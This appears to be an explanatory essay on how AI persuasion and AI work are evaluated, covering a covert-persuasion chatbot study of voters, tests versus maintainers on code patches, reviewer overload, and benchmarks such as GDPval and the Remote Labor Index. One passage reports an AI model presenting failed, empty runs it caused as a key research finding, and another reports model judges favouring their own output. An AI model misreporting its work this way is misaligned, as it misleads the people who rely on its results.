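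A company can't assume that an unlabelled test gives the worst case, since the label made the AI more persuasive in Tomaino's experiments. If participants are told nothing about their partner, as in the study with the debaters, the results also can't show what a label would do.

### From paid participants to voters and customers

Most of these experiments paid people to sit through a conversation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Tadepalli sees no evidence that AI persuasion has had large effects outside studies.

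The best test of this objection is the experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and gave 3,160 registered US voters four weeks to get used to it. For some of them, the chatbot then argued against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot for the eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation in a survey.

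The hidden arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects are equivalent to shifts of about 1 and 21 points in support for a payment of $1,500 a month. Four in ten people in the hidden-persuasion group never saw an argument about basic income, although the researchers had added features to encourage economic topics. Those who did see one moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations. Users also noticed a difference, since they rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

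The tenfold gap is partly due to timing. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation within minutes, but often measured the effect of the hidden arguments days or weeks later. If the open conversation's effect faded to 14% of its original size, as the AI's effect did in the debater study, it would be about 0.05, close to the hidden effect. This comparison is rough because the issues and periods differ. But timing can't explain the whole gap, because among people who had an opening for the argument in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect on those it reached was 0.14, well below the open conversation's 0.36.

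The chatbot in this experiment was also restrained. It could bring up basic income at most once in a relevant conversation, and it wrote a median of 54 words on the subject, compared with 212 in the open one. A company that cared less about losing users could push harder. And some people do choose to sit through a persuasive conversation, such as a shopper who asks an assistant for advice or a donor who replies to a charity's text.

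The two results fit together if one treats reach as a separate quantity:

effect on the public = share of people who have the conversation × effect on those who have it.

If 1% of voters had a conversation that moved their support by 21 points, support in the whole electorate would move by about 0.2 points. If 60% had it, the figure would be about 13 points. Survey experiments estimate how much a conversation moves support, but they provide almost no evidence about how many voters have one. In late September 2026, about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite. The share of voters who have at least one such conversation could be much higher.

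Paid participants are reasonable stand-ins for customers who have already opened a sales chat, although those customers can leave sooner and are spending their own money. They are poor stand-ins for an electorate. They are better for comparing an AI with human persuaders, because both face the same participants, but the comparison still doesn't measure which would be better at getting people to start a conversation. A campaign deciding between canvassers and a chatbot should send each to a different random half of its contact list and include everyone on the list in the results, even people who never reply.

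## Choosing the judge for code and professional work

Programmers did no better than guessing when they tried to tell ChatGPT's code from human code, even though they knew the programming language. *Distinguishing LLM-generated from Human-written Code by Contrastive Learning* (2024) reports that a group judging Python code was right 50% of the time and a group judging Java code 49.75%. Together, the groups labelled 41% of the AI code and 42% of the human code as AI-written. They mostly gave the code's style or logic as their reason, and a few could find nothing to base a verdict on.

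Software was already much better at telling AI code from human code. *Whodunit* (Idialu, Mathews and colleagues, 2024) trained a classifier on solutions to problems from CodeChef, a competitive programming site, some written by people and some by GPT-4. Given one solution of each kind, it would rate the AI's as more likely to be AI-written about 91% of the time. The models in both studies are long out of date, so neither result is much evidence about the code AI writes now.

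Whether an AI wrote the code matters to a teacher, because a student who hands in AI code may not have learned to program. Most other people who rely on code have less reason to care, since a program does the same thing whoever wrote it. In some companies, detection would also reveal little. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company where the share of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) that the company labelled as AI-made rose from almost nothing to about 90%. Knowing that an AI wrote a change there would not show whether it was safe to accept.

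### Five judges of the same code

Suppose an AI fixes a wrong date in a company's invoicing program by copying an existing function and changing the copy. The automated tests pass because the date is now right. A colleague reads the change and sees nothing wrong. The developer who maintains the program objects, because the next change in tax rules will have to be made in both copies. Customers are happy because their invoices are correct. A year later, somebody updates one copy but forgets the other, and the invoices go wrong.

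| Judge | What this judge can check | What this judge misses |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Whether the program gives the expected results in cases that somebody wrote down | Every other case, and whether people can read the code |
| Reviewer | Mistakes visible in the change itself | Faults that show only when the program runs, and anything there was no time to read |
| Maintainer, who has to live with the code | Whether the change fits the rest of the program and will be easy to alter | What users need, and maintainers also differ in taste |
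| User | Whether the program does the job | The code behind it, including security holes |
| Time | Bugs, breakdowns and reversals | Faults that nobody notices or traces to their cause |

A change can pass a stronger check on the list and fail a weaker one. OpenAI points out that tests taken from real projects can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one specific change. An AI that solves the problem another way may fail those tests with code that a maintainer would accept.

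### Tests against maintainers

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured how much tests and maintainers disagree. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects in which automated tests decide whether an AI's fix counts as correct. Four active maintainers of three of these projects reviewed 296 patches (sets of changes) by five AI models, and nearly all of the patches had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if other maintainers rated their reviews highly.

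The maintainers would have merged (accepted into the project) only about a third to a half of the AI patches that passed the tests. When METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. After this adjustment, scores based on the maintainers' decisions were still 24 points lower on average than scores based on the tests, and about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

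METR's error margins leave out the uncertainty in the 68%. With 47 patches, the true figure could be from about 54% to 80%. At 54%, the gap between tests and maintainers would shrink to about 16 points. The disagreement is therefore real, but its size is less certain than METR's margins suggest.

Some of the rejected patches did not fix the problem or broke something else. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Tests don't detect that second kind of fault, so models with similar test scores can differ in quality. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each passed the tests on 60 to 63 of the 95 problems, but METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of the Claude models.

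The tests rejected few valid patches. METR also had maintainers review patches that had failed the tests on 27 problems, and they found a valid patch for only one of those problems.

METR acknowledges that the comparison was unequal. The human patches had already been through review, where contributors usually revise their work after comments, while the AI got one attempt and no feedback. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The maintainers also couldn't run the projects' usual checks, and may have recognised some of the human patches. The results apply to a company that wants to merge AI patches without revision. They are too pessimistic for a developer who sends the AI's first draft back with comments, as most would. All five models are also more than a year old.

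### Reviewers under load

METR's maintainers were paid to read carefully, which many reviewers no longer have time to do. A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers at one company and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, output per developer had roughly doubled. Total pull requests had tripled, but the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

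| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review in which a person wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| A review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and handled most of the extra load by approving changes without comment. The share of pull requests with no human review rose from 11% to 32%. Since the company's total had tripled, the number without human review grew roughly ninefold.

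Reviewers elsewhere are also reading less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, mostly prominent AI developers. People there reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use, and the share was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with it. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on all changes in early 2024. The figure for other changes was 46%, so the decline isn't confined to code known to be AI-written. Some of those other changes probably contained AI code that left no trace.

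In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI help were closed without an explicit review. Two thirds of them came from contributors who owned none of the code in question. These contributions got through faster and with less scrutiny than those of core members, although one would expect maintainers to check strangers' work more carefully.

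Overloaded reviewers are the right judges for a claim that AI code gets through code review, just as an examiner with 200 essays is the right judge of what gets past examiners. But they are poor judges of the code's quality. At the company He and colleagues studied, pull requests were merged at about the same rate throughout. As they point out, this could mean that the code was as good as before or that reviewers had stopped checking it.

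After adjusting for size, changes labelled as AI-made drew about 9% more human comments than other changes by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. The company's reviewers therefore do not seem to have reviewed code less strictly because AI wrote it. Review became lighter in general as AI changes came to make up most of the total.

A company can test whether its reviewers still catch faults by planting changes with known faults in their queue, with management's consent and a safeguard to keep the faults from reaching customers. If reviewers caught 70% of planted faults a year ago and catch 30% now, a steady merge rate is weak evidence of quality. The company can also give a random sample of merged human and AI changes to maintainers who have time to read them and don't know who wrote them.

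### What reverts show

A revert undoes a change already made to the program. At He's company, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly while output doubled. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and that much seems right, because developers would have had to remove the new code if a large part of it had been broken.

A smaller loss of quality could still have gone unnoticed, because developers can only revert faults they find. Suppose 2% of changes are faulty and developers catch and revert 80% of them, so 1.6% of all changes are reverted. If the share of faulty changes doubled to 4% while developers caught only 40% of them, the revert rate would still be 1.6%. With fewer people reading the code, developers could plausibly catch a smaller share of faults.

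The falling share also hides a rise in the number of reverts. Reverts per developer grew about 1.4 times, while pull requests grew 1.8 times. The number matters more than the share to a customer who loses an afternoon to each failure. Bug fixes per developer grew even faster, 2.6 times, but the researchers couldn't tell whether these repaired old faults or new ones. They found no clear difference in how often developers followed an AI-made change with a bug fix rather than a new feature in the same repository within two weeks.

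Problems like the copied invoicing function take much longer than two weeks to appear. The share of AI-made changes at the company rose fastest after November 2025, and the data end in April 2026, so most of its AI code was only a few months old. He and colleagues say their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability. Supporting a claim that AI code holds up over time will take several more years of records from the same developers.

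### When the original is the judge

Rebuilding a program's lost source code can be checked without a human judge. Hobbyists who do this for old games compile their version into machine instructions and compare the result with the original byte by byte. If every byte matches, the two programs do the same thing on the same machine whatever the player does, so the claim that players can't tell them apart needs no margin, sample or reference judge.

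Ordinary tests can't establish this, because a function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs and a test suite tries a few dozen. Even an exact match shows only how the program behaves, since many different source programs compile to the same bytes. If the hobbyists want to add a level to the game, somebody has to read the rebuilt code, so a maintainer is again the right judge of whether it is usable.

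### Peers, clients and employers

Most professional work has no original to match, and evaluators have chosen very different people to judge it. In three tests from 2025 and 2026, the judge was a peer in one, a stand-in for a client in another, and an employer in the third.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Epoch AI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Professionals in the same occupation | Human evaluators, on behalf of a paying client | The staff of the organisation that needs the work |
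| Question | Which piece of work is better? | Would a client accept this as at least equal to the professional's? | Does this meet the standard we set for an employee? |
| Best result in late 2025 | 47.6% as good or better | 2.5% | Not run |
| Best result in November 2026 | No new comparison with professionals | 41.3% | No task |

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on tasks that professionals in 44 occupations drew from their own work. The tasks took an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of them, other professionals in the same occupation saw the request and ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison took over an hour. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons.

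That figure is a little further from parity than it looks, because ties count in the model's favour. If two equally good professionals tied in 10% of comparisons, each would match or beat the other 55% of the time. The graders also agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so one grader's verdict on one task is weak evidence.

The graders may also have guessed which work was the AI's. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the filenames but did not edit the content. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. A grader who dislikes or admires AI could let that affect the ranking. An evaluator can check for this by asking graders at the end which deliverable they thought was the AI's, and comparing the preferences of those who guessed right with those of the rest.

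Later results from the same family of tests compare models with each other. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 1861 on a variant called GDPval-AA v2, more than 100 points above Claude Fable 5. These are Elo ratings, which come from chess, and a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. The ratings help a buyer choose between models, but they don't measure how often either model would beat a professional.

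The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects that real clients commissioned, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Evaluators compare the AI's deliverable with the paid professional's and judge whether a client would accept the AI's version. When the benchmark was released in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 reported 41.3% for that model at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Part of the earlier rise came from better software around the models, so the scores reflect both the model and that software.

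In late 2025, peers found the best AI about as good as a professional nearly half the time, while judges standing in for clients accepted one piece of work in forty. The choice of judge explains only part of this difference. The index included animation and 3D design projects, and its best agent was a different system. Scale AI also found that 35.7% of failed submissions were incomplete or malformed, with truncated videos, missing files or even empty folders that any judge would reject.

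The question judges answer also matters. A peer who ranks two reports has to prefer one even if both are unusable, and half of the AI's reports could win even if one in ten contained an error that would make a client lose a lawsuit. Clients decide whether to accept one piece of work, and may refuse it for a single bad fault. But the index's evaluators had not paid for anything, whereas a real client might accept a worse logo for a tenth of the price or ask for changes before deciding.

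A third design has professionals write down what the client needs. According to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*, the freelance marketplace Upwork took 322 jobs that human freelancers had already completed to the client's satisfaction. Expert freelancers wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job, and an AI succeeded only if it met every critical and important one. An AI that meets each of ten such criteria 90% of the time, independently, would complete only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the jobs. But Upwork included only fixed-price jobs with a clearly defined scope, so they were easier to automate than freelance work in general.

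Epoch AI tested models on its own work. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got roughly what a new employee would get, including a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt with no human help. The best two met 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that a score of 65% is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it.

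An employer can see failures that a client might miss. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, for example, GPT-6 Astra set a limit on their answers so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. A client who received only a tidy write-up could easily have believed that finding. Someone who knows how such experiments work and has to build the next one on the result is much more likely to look at the empty runs.

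In the second round, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, again found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about equally on Epoch's benchmark index. On a data centre analysis, two Claude models did reach the level Epoch would expect of a contractor. The organisation, task and work were the same under both standards, so the verdict depended on whether Epoch judged the work as a contractor's or an employee's.

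Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41% of projects by a client's standard and on none of Epoch's tasks by an employer's standard. Both results can be right, because a freelance client supplies a brief and receives a file, while an employer expects people to work out which question is worth asking. Hong found that the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt.

However, the way Epoch chose its tasks made a result of zero more likely. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If an employer drops each task once a model can do it, models will always fail most of the remaining test, even as they take over more of the work. An evaluator who copies this design should keep the solved tasks in the total.

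The evaluator should also have employees do some of the tasks and mix their work with the models' before grading. METR's maintainers turned down about a third of human patches that their own projects had merged, and a research organisation might find that its graders also reject some of its own staff's work. Blind grading would help too, since the graders are judging work that might replace their own.

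### Models that prefer their own work

Hiring professionals to judge every deliverable is slow and expensive, so evaluators are tempted to use a model instead. But Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious fault in a judge that must compare the two.

An agreement rate can hide this fault. Patwardhan and colleagues trained an automated grader that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, not far below the 71% at which the experts agreed with one another. Suppose that experts prefer the AI's work in 40% of comparisons. If the grader's disagreements with them fall equally on both sides, it will also report 40%. If all of them favour the AI, it will report

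40% + 34% = 74%,

with exactly the same agreement rate. Nothing in the GDPval results suggests that its grader was this biased, and Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts. But anyone who uses a model as a judge should check which side its mistakes favour, using pairs of human and AI work that experts have already ranked.

A judge's general preference for AI work matters less when every candidate comes from the same model, because it gives none of them an advantage. For example, Patwardhan and colleagues had GPT-5 choose the best of four attempts at a task. The preference matters more when the model has to decide whether its own draft should replace a colleague's.

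Hong's finding could also matter for code review. At one point, AI had written about 90% of pull requests at He's company and reviewed about 84%. The finding comes from research tasks, and nobody has shown that it carries over to these reviewers. But if an AI reviewer tends to approve code like its own, its approval adds little beyond the author's own confidence. The company could test this by planting the same known faults in human-written and AI-written code and comparing how many the AI reviewer catches in each.
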